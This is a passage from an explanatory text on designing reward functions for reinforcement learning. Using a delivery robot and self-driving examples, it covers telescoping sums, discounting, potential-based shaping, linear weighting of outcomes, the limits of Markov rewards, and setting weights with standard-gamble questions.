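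A telescoping sum depends only on the first and last values, so it is unsuitable for outcomes whose harm depends on how long they last. The reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator, has a weight of −2 on the *change* in how much of the car overlaps the pavement. A car that drives fully onto the pavement loses 2, then regains 2 when it returns to the road. The term adds up to 0 over the whole trip, whether the car spent one second on the pavement or ten minutes. Multiplying the overlap itself by the length of each time step would give a total that grows with the time spent there. The reward function also includes the change in collision damage, where a telescoping sum is suitable because damage remains until someone repairs it.

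A maximum, such as the peak acceleration during a trip, can be written as a sum over time steps if the state includes the highest value so far. If $m_t$ is the highest acceleration up to step $t$, with $m_0 = 0$, the per-step term is the increase $m_t - m_{t-1}$.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 | |
| Highest so far | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 | |
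| Per-step term | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The terms add up to the peak. The agent needs to observe $m_t$ too, because the same braking brings a penalty of 3 at one moment and none at another. Once the car has reached 6, it can brake at 5 for the rest of the trip with no further penalty. If a passenger would object to that, they care about something other than the peak.

### Averages and ratios

The same method works for any quantity that a program can keep up to date. The state stores the running value, and the per-step term is the change in that value. This technically makes averages and ratios add up over time steps, but the resulting rewards are odd.

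If all runs have the same length, the average ranks them the same way as the total. For example, the average cleanliness of a floor over an eight-hour shift is just the total divided by a constant. When runs vary in length, each minute's share of the average depends on the run's final length, which isn't known until it ends. The agent can also change the length to improve its score. A car penalised for its passengers' average discomfort could do this by driving slowly and smoothly around the car park after a rough trip.

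Ratios are common in the regulation of self-driving cars. California requires companies to report miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. People also calculate miles per collision and per fatality. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot wants to minimise collisions per kilometre and uses changes in the running ratio as the per-step term. If the robot collides once in its first kilometre, the ratio is 1. A second kilometre without a collision lowers it to 0.5, so the robot earns half a unit even if that kilometre was an unnecessary detour.

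Averaging collisions per kilometre over runs can also give the wrong overall rate. Suppose one run covers 1 kilometre with one collision and another covers 9 kilometres with none. The runs' rates are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, but the robot has had one collision in 10 kilometres, a rate of 0.1. Expected return is an average over runs, so it would be based on 0.5, while the operator's safety report would show 0.1. Kilometres per collision would be worse, because it is undefined for a run without collisions.

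The remedy is to measure the two parts of the ratio separately. A company that wants fewer than one collision per million kilometres of progress could give 1 for each kilometre and −1,000,000 for each collision. The expected return,

$$E[\text{kilometres}] - 1{,}000{,}000 \times E[\text{collisions}],$$

is positive exactly when the overall collision rate is below the limit. This doesn't rank policies by the ratio itself. Of two policies with the same acceptable collision rate, the one that makes more progress gets the higher expected return, which is probably what the company wants anyway.

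### Reading the total

Knox's three rewards for the grid have quite different totals. The table gives them for two runs that start ten steps from the goal. One run goes straight there, and the other takes one step away first, so it takes twelve steps.

| Reward per step | Direct run | Run with one step away | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 until the goal | −10 | −12 | Minus the time to the goal |
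| 1 towards the goal, 0 otherwise | 10 | 11 | The number of steps towards the goal |
| 0 towards the goal, −1 otherwise | 0 | −1 | Minus the number of other steps |

Only the first total is what the designer wanted. The third also ranks these two runs correctly, but it fails when there is a wall in the way.

A total is easier to check when it is in plain units. The scale of the weights is arbitrary, so the robot's designer can set the weight on minutes to −1, which puts every return in minutes. Suppose for now that a delivery has a weight of 80. A normal 20-minute delivery then has a return of 60, a 40-minute delivery has a return of 40, and a cancelled run has a return of 0. The designer can ask the operator whether one delivery is worth up to 80 minutes of the robot's time, and can be sure that a return of 95 must come from a bug. Money would also work as a unit, and Knox and colleagues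 propose it for driving.

### Discounting

Many reinforcement learning systems use a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, even for tasks that end. The return then becomes

$$G_\gamma(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The per-step terms no longer add up to the outcome variables, because the same minute or collision counts for less if it comes later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the minutes in a run of $T$ minutes add up to $(1 - 0.9^T)/0.1$, which never reaches 10 however long the run is.

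Discounting the robot's rewards by a factor of 0.9 per minute changes its decisions. In a 40-minute delivery, discounting reduces the total time penalty from 40 to 9.85. It reduces the delivery reward from 80 to 1.31, because that reward arrives on the last step, when rewards keep only 1.6% of their value. The return falls from 40 to about −8.5, which is worse than the 0 for cancelling. The return for a normal delivery falls from 60 to about 2. The robot would do better to cancel any delivery of 22 minutes or more, whereas the operator's limit is 80 minutes.

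Knox suggests getting a feel for a discount factor $\gamma$ by calculating how many steps it takes for a reward to shrink to 10% of its value, which is $\ln 0.1 / \ln \gamma$. Driving systems often use steps of 0.1 seconds, which gives the following times.

| Discount factor per step | Time until 10% remains | Time until 1% remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.19 s | 4.37 s |
| 0.99 | 22.9 s | 45.8 s |
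| 0.999 | 230 s | 460 s |

Even with a discount factor of 0.99, a collision one minute away has only about 0.24% of its full weight if each step lasts 0.1 seconds. The length of the step matters as much as the factor. The driving system that acts every 0.4 seconds also uses 0.99, but it gives a reward 92 seconds away about 10% of its full weight.

Knox separates two discount factors that people often confuse. The *problem-side* factor is part of the task. It determines how the return is calculated when evaluating a policy, and therefore how policies rank. The *algorithmic* factor is a setting of the learning algorithm. Lowering it tends to make learning more stable, but the algorithm then optimises an objective further from the task's. In the deep reinforcement learning papers Knox has seen, the algorithmic factor is never above 0.999 and usually no more than 0.99.

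Knox advises designers to leave all *episodic* tasks, those that end, undiscounted in the problem definition. The plain sum is finite anyway, people don't discount outcomes exponentially when they judge them, and a discounted return is harder to read. If the stakeholder wants things done quickly, the time taken can be an outcome variable with its own weight. The algorithm can still discount, so a robot that trains with a factor of 0.9 may learn to cancel 40-minute deliveries. But the designer can tell that the training is at fault, not the reward function, because the robot's undiscounted return is 0 when 40 was available. With an algorithmic factor of 0.99, the delivery is worth about 21, so the robot has a reason to set out.

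A training program may also stop a run early, such as at a time limit unrelated to the task. Knox's rule is to count nothing further when the task itself ends, but to add the estimated remaining return when the program cuts the run short. Without that estimate, a robot that the program stops 30 minutes into a 40-minute delivery has a return of −30 and may learn not to set out, even though the last ten minutes would have added 70.

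### Tasks that never end

*Continuing* tasks, such as routing internet traffic or controlling the temperature of a data centre, have no end point at which to total the rewards, so designers usually discount later ones. The discount factor may then determine which policy is best. In one of Knox's examples, an agent chooses between two loops of equal length. One gives a reward of 1 immediately, and the other gives a reward of 2 one step later. The first loop is better if the discount factor is below 0.5, and the second if it is above. Over a long period, the second loop earns twice as much undiscounted reward.

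Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, make a more basic objection. A policy is usually defined as optimal if it has the highest possible discounted return from every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate choice for each state. In large problems it can't, so it has to use something more compact, such as a neural network, which can represent only some policies. One of these may have a higher return from some states and another from others, in which case neither is optimal by this definition.

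The designer could settle the matter by comparing returns from a fixed set of starting states. But an agent that runs for years may never see those states again, and discounting makes the comparison depend almost entirely on its first moments. Naik and colleagues would rank policies by their average reward per step instead:

$$\bar r(\pi) = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right].$$

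The average gives every policy a single number, so there is always a best policy among those the agent can represent. Averaging causes no trouble here because the agent can't change the length of a task that never ends. In theory, a discount factor close enough to 1 would lead to the same best policy, but how close depends on the environment, and most algorithms become unstable as the factor approaches 1. Naik and colleagues object to using a discount to define the task, but accept that an algorithm could still use one.

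The line between the two kinds of task isn't sharp. Naik and colleagues regard tasks with extremely long episodes as "episodic in name only".

### Reward shaping

A robot that gets a reward of 80 only when it hands over a parcel may wander for many runs before it earns anything, and even then it can't tell which of its moves helped. Designers often use reward shaping to give it earlier feedback (Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of 19 papers on autonomous driving), but this can go badly wrong. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

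Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the extra reward and described a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which estimates how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In Klassen's (2016) slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a bicycle loses 1 for every move and gets 100 at the goal. Adding a bonus of 3 for moving forward makes a step forward and a step back worth $2 - 1 = 1$ in total, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the 3 is instead a difference in potential, the bicycle gains 3 moving forward and loses 3 moving back, so the two moves total $-2$, as they did before shaping.

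Without discounting, the extra rewards along any run telescope just as progress did:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

With discounting, the sum is $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the potential is 0 wherever a run can end, both expressions reduce to $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the shaped return is

$$G'(\tau) = G(\tau) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent's actions can't change the difference between $G'$ and $G$. The returns of policies that begin in the same states therefore all shift by the same amount, which leaves the policies' ranking unchanged.

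In the grid, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The original −1 per step becomes 0 for a step closer to the goal and −2 for a step away. This resembles Knox's third reward but behaves differently at a wall. An agent that pushes against the wall doesn't move, so its potential stays the same and it still loses 1 per step. Suppose the agent starts at a distance of ten, ignoring walls, and the way around the wall takes sixteen steps, three of them away from the goal. The shaped return is −6, which is the original −16 plus the starting distance of 10, so the error from ignoring walls cancels.

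The totals stay in the same order, but the agent gets useful feedback sooner. Suppose the robot's potential is 80 minus the minutes still needed, or 0 once the run is over. A minute of good progress then has a reward of $-1 + 1 = 0$ and a wasted minute has a reward of −1, so the rewards differ long before any parcel arrives. According to Klassen's slides, the ideal potential is the best return still achievable from each state, as it is here. Knowing that return exactly would make learning almost unnecessary, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets this estimate from models that interpret images and improves it during training.

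### When shaping is safe

The potential must be 0 in every state where a run can end, including failures and cancellations. Suppose a customer is 90 minutes away, so a delivery has a return of $80 - 90 = -10$ and the robot should cancel. The designer sets the potential to minus the number of minutes still needed, which is −90 at the start, but forgets to set it to 0 when the robot cancels.

| Run | Original return | Shaped correctly | Shaped with the mistake |
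|---|---|---|---|
| 90-minute delivery | −10 | 80 | 80 |
| Cancelled | 0 | 90 | 0 |

Correct shaping adds 90 to both runs. With the mistake, the cancelled run doesn't get the 90, so the robot sets out on a delivery that the operator doesn't want.

Some researchers break this rule on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if the only reward is at the goal and all endings have a potential of 0, every run that misses the goal has the same return, even one that nearly reached it. Its method lets endings keep their potentials, which gives up the guarantee in the hope of faster learning.

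The policies being compared must also start from the same distribution of states. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for tasks of unlimited length, this condition is necessary and sufficient for every potential to preserve the policies' ranking. Shaping adds 90 to the robot's return on a run for the distant customer but only 20 on a normal run, so a designer can't use shaped returns to compare the two.

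Klassen's slides add the condition that every policy must eventually end the run if the task is undiscounted. If there is a discount, $\gamma$ in the formula for $F$ must match the algorithm's discount factor, or the intermediate potentials won't cancel.

The method can be extended to let the potential change during training, as long as the agent loses exactly as much on leaving a state as it gained on entering it. Letting the potential depend on actions as well is riskier. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for turning any extra reward into a potential, which seemed to preserve the best policy until later work showed that it could change that policy. The researchers who showed this proposed gradually reducing the shaping to zero before training ends.

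Even where the ranking is safe, the guarantee doesn't ensure that a particular algorithm will find the top policy. Knox warns that people often overlook its assumptions, one of which is that the agent can store a separate value for each state. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) considers how well such guarantees hold in modern systems, which reuse old experience and rescale rewards. Bahrpeyma regards it as unresolved how the learner's stability relates to how fast the shaping changes.

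### Keeping shaping separate

Knox recommends first writing an aligned reward function without shaping, then adding shaping as a second function if learning needs help. The first function defines the task and the second contains advice about how to do it, so a designer can change the advice without changing the task. The two can also have different discount factors, so the robot's true return can stay undiscounted and in minutes while the shaping uses whatever factor the algorithm needs.

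Separate functions also make mistakes easier to find. The designer can plot both returns during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the true return falls, the agent is collecting the extra reward at the expense of the task. With one combined function, the designer would see only a rising return.

A car that drives badly at first may score best under the true collision penalty by staying parked, and so never learn to drive. This can tempt designers to set the penalty too low. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the correct penalty in the true reward function and adding temporary shaping that offsets most of it early in training. They would then withdraw the shaping as the car improves, until the full penalty applies.

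## Combining the outcomes with fixed weights

Once every outcome variable adds up over time steps, the designer can combine the per-step terms with fixed weights. For the delivery robot, with returns in minutes, the reward at each step is

$$R = 80\,\phi_{\text{delivered}} - \phi_{\text{minutes}} - c\,\phi_{\text{collisions}}.$$

The 80 is still provisional, and $c$ is the number of minutes the operator would give up to avoid one collision. Nobody has asked the operator for this number yet.

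### What fixed weights imply

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the things being added are correlated. Expected return is therefore the weights times the average outcomes:

$$E[G(\tau)] = E\left[\sum_i w_i\,x_i(\tau)\right] = \sum_i w_i\,E[x_i(\tau)].$$

For the lottery in which the robot collides on one run in 100, the averages were 0.99 parcels, 19.9 minutes and 0.01 collisions, so the expected return is

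$$0.99 \times 80 - 19.9 - 0.01c = 59.3 - 0.01c.$$

Averaging the returns of the two kinds of run, 60 and $-10 - c$, gives the same answer, but the designer needs to know only the three averages, not the individual runs.

The weights set fixed exchange rates between outcomes. A delivery is worth 80 minutes whether it is the first of the day or the fiftieth, and whether or not the robot has already hit something.

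Policies with the same average outcomes must also have the same expected return, as the two driving policies did when progress was the only variable. Suppose a trajectory now covers a whole working day. One policy delivers ten parcels on half the days and none on the rest, and another delivers five every day. If they take the same time and cause no collisions, they have the same expected return, because both average five deliveries a day. An operator whose customers rely on a daily service would much prefer the second policy, but no weights on these three variables can express that preference.

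### Reasons to try it first

Knox advises designers to keep a linear form despite such cases, partly because people can read it. His slides include a reward function for crossing intersections that Isele and colleagues published in 2018. It subtracts 0.01 for every step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. Anyone can work out that one collision cancels out ten successful crossings, and can object if ten seems too few.

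A linear form also has few numbers to find, just two ratios for the robot. Letting every pair of variables interact would add 3 weights for three variables and 45 for ten.

These few numbers are relatively easy to fit. If a stakeholder prefers lottery A to lottery B, the weights must satisfy

$$\sum_i w_i\left(E_A[x_i] - E_B[x_i]\right) > 0.$$

The differences in brackets are known numbers, so each answer is a linear inequality in the unknown weights. Standard software can find weights that satisfy thousands of these inequalities, or show that none exist. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), about recovering a reward function from observed behaviour, uses a linear approximation of the reward for problems that may have infinitely many states. Shi and Knox credit Ng and Russell with arguing that linear reward functions are necessary for feasible computation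 and generally sufficient. "Necessary" now looks too strong, since RLHF systems routinely fit neural networks to people's choices. But Shi and Knox's own fitting method depends on the geometry of linear inequalities.

A designer can also change the weights without measuring the outcomes again. Suppose the robot has two policies, one fast and one careful, with the averages below.

| Policy | Deliveries | Minutes | Collisions | Expected return, $c$ = 1,000 | Expected return, $c$ = 10,000 |
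|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.998 | 18 | 0.002 | 59.8 | 41.8 |
| Careful | 0.9995 | 25 | 0.0005 | 54.5 | 50.0 |

If the operator decides that collisions matter ten times as much as first thought, the designer can recalculate the last column on paper and switch policies without sending the robot out again.

*Successor features* extend this calculation to single decisions. For each state and action, the agent stores the expected future total of every per-step term if it takes that action and then follows a particular policy. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) shows that multiplying these totals by any set of weights and adding the results gives the policy's value under those weights. An agent with several stored policies can then choose, at each step, the action with the highest value under any of them. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*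 (2016) proves that the resulting policy does at least as well as each stored policy. How far it can fall short of the best possible policy depends partly on how far the new weights are from the nearest weights for which the agent has already found an optimal policy. An agent can therefore adapt with little computation when its operator changes the weights slightly, but may need more training after a large change.

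The linear form is also used for large problems. In 2019 OpenAI trained its program for the video game Dota 2 on a linear combination of signals from the game, weighted by how much the designers thought each one mattered.

### When fixed weights are right

*Multi-attribute utility theory* studies decisions with several objectives, and Peter Fishburn, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa worked out when a person's preferences among lotteries can be written as a sum with one part for each variable:

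$$u(x) = u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + \dots + u_n(x_n).$$

The condition is *additive independence*, which holds if the person cares only about how likely each value of each variable is, and not about which values occur together.

Suppose the robot carries a lamp in one parcel and the lamp's only bulb in another. Under one policy, both parcels arrive half the time and neither arrives otherwise. Under a second policy, exactly one arrives, with equal probability of it being the lamp or the bulb. Each parcel has a 50% chance of arriving under either policy, so additive independence implies that the customer is indifferent between them. But a real customer would prefer the first policy, because the lamp is useless without the bulb. If the parcels instead held two copies of the same urgent document, the customer would prefer the second policy, because one copy is enough and that policy always delivers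 one.

Additive independence allows each $u_i$ to be a curve. For example, the fifth delivery of the day might add less than the first. A linear reward function also needs every $u_i$ to be a straight line, so that only the average of each variable matters. One test for deliveries is whether a person is indifferent between an even chance of ten parcels or none and a guaranteed five.

A single condition covers both requirements. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) describes a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 about combining the preferences of a group. The theorem can also be applied to outcome variables. Suppose a stakeholder ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function $u$, and is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each variable the same average. Then $u$ must be a weighted sum of the variables, plus a constant. The linear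 form is therefore justified if the stakeholder accepts the ties that earlier looked like a defect.

To see why, take two outcomes and a third that lies halfway between them on every variable. A fair coin toss between the first two has the same averages as the third, so the stakeholder is indifferent between the toss and the third outcome. The value of the third outcome must therefore be the average of the other two values. The same argument works with a biased coin for any other outcome on the line between the first two. A function with this property for every pair of outcomes is linear.

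Few stakeholders will meet the condition exactly, but a designer can often get close by choosing the variables well. If each run involves one parcel, "delivered" is either 0 or 1, and two points lie on a straight line, so diminishing value can't arise within a run. For minutes, the operator would have to say whether going from 20 to 30 is as bad as going from 50 to 60, and for hot food it probably isn't.

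### Putting the curve into a new variable

When fixed weights fail, designers usually add a variable and keep the existing weights. For the operator who wants a daily service, the new variable could be 1 on a day with no deliveries and 0 otherwise. If its weight is −100, the two policies no longer tie.

| Policy | Average deliveries | Share of days with no deliveries | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
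| Ten parcels or none | 5 | 0.5 | 350 |
| Five every day | 5 | 0 | 400 |

The designer can fix the lamp and bulb case the same way, by adding a third variable that is 1 only if both arrive. The designer can also represent diminishing value by splitting deliveries into two variables. If the operator values the first five deliveries of a day at 80 minutes each and any further ones at 40, the ten-or-none policy averages 2.5 of each kind and earns 300, while the steady policy earns 400. With more variables, the designer could approximate any smooth curve.

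Adding a variable for empty days makes individual rewards harder to interpret. Its value is known only at the end of the day, which is late feedback for a robot that was idle all morning. Instead of penalizing an empty day by 100, the designer could add a reward of 100 when the first parcel arrives. This raises every day's return by 100, so the ranking of days stays the same. But the first delivery is now worth 180 and each later one 80, so the weight on deliveries alone no longer gives the value of a delivery.

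The state also has to include more information, as it did for peak acceleration. A marker for whether the robot has made a delivery today can double the number of states, and a count from zero to ten multiplies it by eleven.

A linear reward function can represent any preferences if the designer is free to add any variable. For example, the designer could define a single variable called "how much the operator likes this day" and give it a weight of 1. So the claim that linear reward functions are generally sufficient means little until we know which variables are allowed. The advantages of a linear form depend on having a small number of variables that people can understand and measure, and each added variable reduces those advantages.

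### Limits that more memory removes

A reward function is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. Nearly all reinforcement learning uses this kind. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) covers three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each, it gives examples of tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

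One of their examples is an agent in a grid that should always move in the same direction, with any of the four directions being acceptable. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward can make those four policies better than all others. A smaller example with two states, and the same two actions in each, shows why. Suppose the designer wants the agent to choose a different action in each state, which two policies do. A reward function that makes both policies optimal has to make both actions optimal in each state, so choosing the same action in both states is optimal too.

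Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a given task and finite environment, or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, using 200 sets for each variation. In nearly every variation, some of the sets were impossible to express. Real goals are not random collections of policies, so this doesn't mean designers will often have this trouble. They also prove that a task may be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward function working in all of them, which is a more practical warning for designers.

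Giving the agent some memory solves the grid problem. If the state includes the direction of the first move, the designer can penalise every move in another direction. Bowling and colleagues explain in general when such memory is needed. They start with the four classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern for ranking lotteries:

- *Completeness*: the stakeholder can compare any two lotteries, and may be indifferent.
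- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A stakeholder satisfies all four exactly when some function $u$ of whole histories ranks lotteries correctly by its expected value. (People often break these axioms when they choose, which causes trouble when a designer asks them for weights.) Given $u$, there is always a reward that adds up to it. The reward for a step $t$ after history $h$ is the change in value:

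$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

The sum telescopes, as it did for progress. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so a learner may have no practical way to store what it needs.

Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, and prove that all five hold exactly when a Markov reward function, with a discount factor that may vary between steps, ranks lotteries as the stakeholder does. Without discounting, the axiom concerns a coin toss between two histories. If one extra step has to go at the start of one of them, the stakeholder must not care which:

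$$\tfrac{1}{2}(t \cdot h_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}h_2 \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{2}(t \cdot h_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}h_1.$$

The preferences of the operator who wants a daily service violate this axiom. Let $h_1$ be a day with one delivery, $h_2$ a day with none, and $t$ an extra delivery, and let a coin toss decide between $h_1$ and $h_2$. If $t$ is added to $h_1$, the outcome is either two deliveries, worth 260 with the bonus, or an empty day worth 0, for an average of 130. If $t$ is added to $h_2$ instead, the outcome is one delivery either way, worth 180 with the bonus. The conflict disappears if the state includes a marker for whether a delivery has already been made that day, because first and later deliveries then become different steps with different rewards.

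Risk aversion about the total return causes a similar problem. Skalse and Abate describe someone who prefers a sure reward of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model this with a *concave* function of the total, one that rises more slowly as the total grows, such as the square root. A Markov reward can't reproduce such a function in general. Earning 9 when the total is 0 raises the square root from 0 to 3, but earning 9 when the total is 16 raises it only from 4 to 5. The same step would need a reward of 3 in one case and 1 in the other.

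Skalse and Abate prove a stronger result for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markov reward functions rank all sequences of states and actions in the same order, their returns differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. The theorem covers every sequence that anyone could write down, including those the environment makes impossible. Knox's driving example, where any negative number for a crash gave the same order, is consistent with the theorem because it has only three outcomes. Skalse and Abate note that if possible trajectories never rejoin after branching, the designer can transform the returns however they like by changing the rewards at the ends. They consider this a poor general solution because it requires detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward function would stop working in other environments.

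Storing the total so far removes the difficulty without a tree. The reward for each step is then the change in the square root of the total. The drawback is that the state must include a number with many possible values.

### Limits that more memory does not remove

Some preferences violate the four classical axioms, so no reward function can express those preferences as a ranking by expected return, however much the agent remembers.

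The most common exception is probably a limit on an average. Suppose the operator wants as many deliveries as possible, provided that collisions average no more than 0.01 a day. A fast policy makes 12 deliveries a day with 0.02 collisions, and a slow one makes 8 with 0.01. The operator chooses the slow policy, because the fast one exceeds the limit. Now suppose the robot stays in the depot on half of all days, chosen at random. The fast policy then averages 6 deliveries and 0.01 collisions a day, and the slow one 4 deliveries and 0.005 collisions. Both are within the limit, so the operator switches to the fast policy. This breaks independence, because mixing both policies with the same third option should not change which one the operator prefers. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal and show that limits of this kind can also break continuity.

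Halving the number of days halves both policies' expected returns, so a weighted sum always ranks them in the same order. It can still lead to the right policy here. If we ignore minutes, the fast policy is worth $960 - 0.02c$ and the slow one $640 - 0.01c$, so the slow policy beats both the fast one and the depot whenever $c$ is between 32,000 and 64,000. The designer could find such a value by raising $c$ until the trained robot meets the limit. But $c$ is then tuned to one robot in one town and no longer measures how bad the operator thinks a collision is.

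An absolute priority violates continuity. If no number of deliveries could make up for a higher chance of collision, then any gamble that risks a collision is worse than staying in the depot. A very large $c$ only approximates this. With $c$ at 1,000,000 minutes, the robot will still set out on a normal delivery if the chance of a collision is below about 1 in 17,000. Operators who say that safety comes first may well accept that risk, because a robot that gave collisions absolute priority would never leave the depot. If they do, a large weight describes their preferences better than an absolute priority does.

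Penalising variance also expresses dislike of risk, but it behaves differently from a concave function. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance, and then chooses between 0 and 1. With a large enough penalty on variance, its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They point out that adding the first reward to the state solves this case, but this only lets a reward function express the best policy, not the whole ranking of policies. With a penalty of 3 per unit of variance, a fair coin toss between totals of 0 and 1 scores $0.5 - 3 \times 0.25 = -0.25$, which is worse than a certain 0, even though the toss can't turn out worse than 0. Under any function $u$, the expected value of a coin toss lies between the values of its two results, so no reward function can rank the toss below both. A stakeholder who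 notices that the penalty does this may prefer to use a concave function instead.

Skalse and Abate's main theorem covers rankings that depend only on a policy's expected total for each of several rewards. If any Markov reward function on the same states reproduces such a ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Outside a few trivial cases, such as a limit that every policy meets, no Markov reward function can reproduce rankings based on limits on averages, absolute priorities or a policy's worst score on any objective. The theorem is good support for Knox's insistence on a weighted sum, because a more complicated formula for combining the same averages gains the designer nothing. The daily service is an exception only because the share of empty days is not a function of average deliveries, which is why it needed a separate variable.

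They judge a reward function by how it ranks all policies, not just by which one it ranks first, because training on a hard problem rarely finds the best policy. A designer who cares only about the best policy has more freedom, as the range of values for $c$ shows.

Skalse and Abate also consider instructions about what must remain possible, such as "always be able to get back to the depot". If the designer knows a town completely, a reward function could penalise entering any state from which the depot can't be reached. But those states differ from town to town, and Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward function expresses a task of this kind in every environment.

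Specialised algorithms exist for many of these objectives, including limits, absolute priorities and some kinds of risk aversion. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. One is the *reward machine*, which switches between reward functions as events occur and so formalises the markers described above. Another is *linear temporal logic*, which states the task as a formula that is true or false of a whole trajectory. The paper proves that each of these two can express tasks that the other can't, and concludes that no formalism is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. A designer who abandons the weighted sum therefore has to choose a replacement that can express the particular preference the sum couldn't, and usually needs a different learning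 algorithm as well.

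## Setting the weights by asking about trade-offs and gambles

In the third step of his procedure, Knox tunes the weights until the reward function ranks lotteries as the stakeholder does. The delivery robot has a provisional weight of 80 for a delivery and an unknown weight $c$ for a collision. There are so few weights that the designer can work them out by hand from a conversation with the operator. The designer's questions come from decision analysis, which helps people choose between options with uncertain results.

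### A unit and a sure trade-off

Only the proportions between weights matter, so the designer starts by fixing one of them. A good unit is something the operator deals with every day and can picture in both small and large amounts. Minutes are a good unit for the robot's reward function, and their weight is already set at −1.

For deliveries, the designer asks about runs that involve no risk. Suppose the customer lived further away. How long would the trip have to be before the operator would rather cancel it? The operator would send the robot on a 60-minute trip but not on a 100-minute one, and after some thought settles on 80. A delivery after 80 minutes is then exactly as good as a cancelled run, which has a return of 0:

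$$w_{\text{delivered}} - 80 = 0.$$

A delivery is therefore worth 80, as the designer had assumed, and a normal 20-minute delivery has a return of 60.

Asking for the same weight in another way is a useful check. Fixed weights imply that the operator would accept a trip of up to 160 minutes if the robot carried two parcels to one address. An operator who would accept at most 110 minutes values the second parcel at only 30 minutes, and no single weight on deliveries can express that.

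### Gambles for rare and grave outcomes

Asking about trade-offs between certain outcomes works badly for collisions. Nobody knowingly sends a robot out to hit someone, so the operator has never had to decide how many minutes to give up to prevent a collision that was sure to happen. The operator does make decisions about small chances of a collision, so the designer should ask about those.

Decision analysts use the *standard gamble*, in which an interviewer changes the odds of a gamble, such as driving, until the person finds it exactly as good as a sure outcome, such as staying parked. Health researchers use it to value states of illness. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* describes the usual version, in which the sure outcome is living in some state of health, and the gamble gives perfect health with probability $p$ and immediate death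 otherwise. The value of the state is the lowest $p$ the person would accept, on a scale where death is 0 and perfect health is 1.

For the robot, the sure outcome is a cancelled run. The gamble gives a normal delivery, with a return of 60, or a collision after 10 minutes with the parcel undelivered, with a return of $-10 - c$. The operator refuses a 1 in 100 chance of collision, accepts 1 in 10,000, and can't decide at 1 in 1,000. At that point the possible gain balances the possible loss:

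$$0.999 \times 60 = 0.001 \times (10 + c).$$

The left-hand side is 59.94, so $10 + c$ is 59,940 and $c$ is 59,930. The finished reward function is

$$R = 80\,\phi_{\text{delivered}} - \phi_{\text{minutes}} - 59{,}930\,\phi_{\text{collisions}}.$$

One run that ends in a collision cancels out the returns of 999 normal deliveries. The weight is also equal to nearly 42 days of the robot's time, working day and night. (A designer can run the same equation backwards on a finished reward function to find out how much risk it tolerates.)

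*Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire* describes two ways to vary the odds: lowering the chance of success step by step, or jumping between high and low values, such as 100%, then 10%, then 90%. For rare events, it makes sense to change the odds by factors of ten, as the robot's designer did, and then narrow the gap. The same article mentions an earlier study in which researchers posted a paper version to patients and judged it unworkable because many had trouble understanding the task. Another paper version agreed well with a computer version, so the paper format may not have been the problem. A designer who has only one operator to ask should still interview them face to face.

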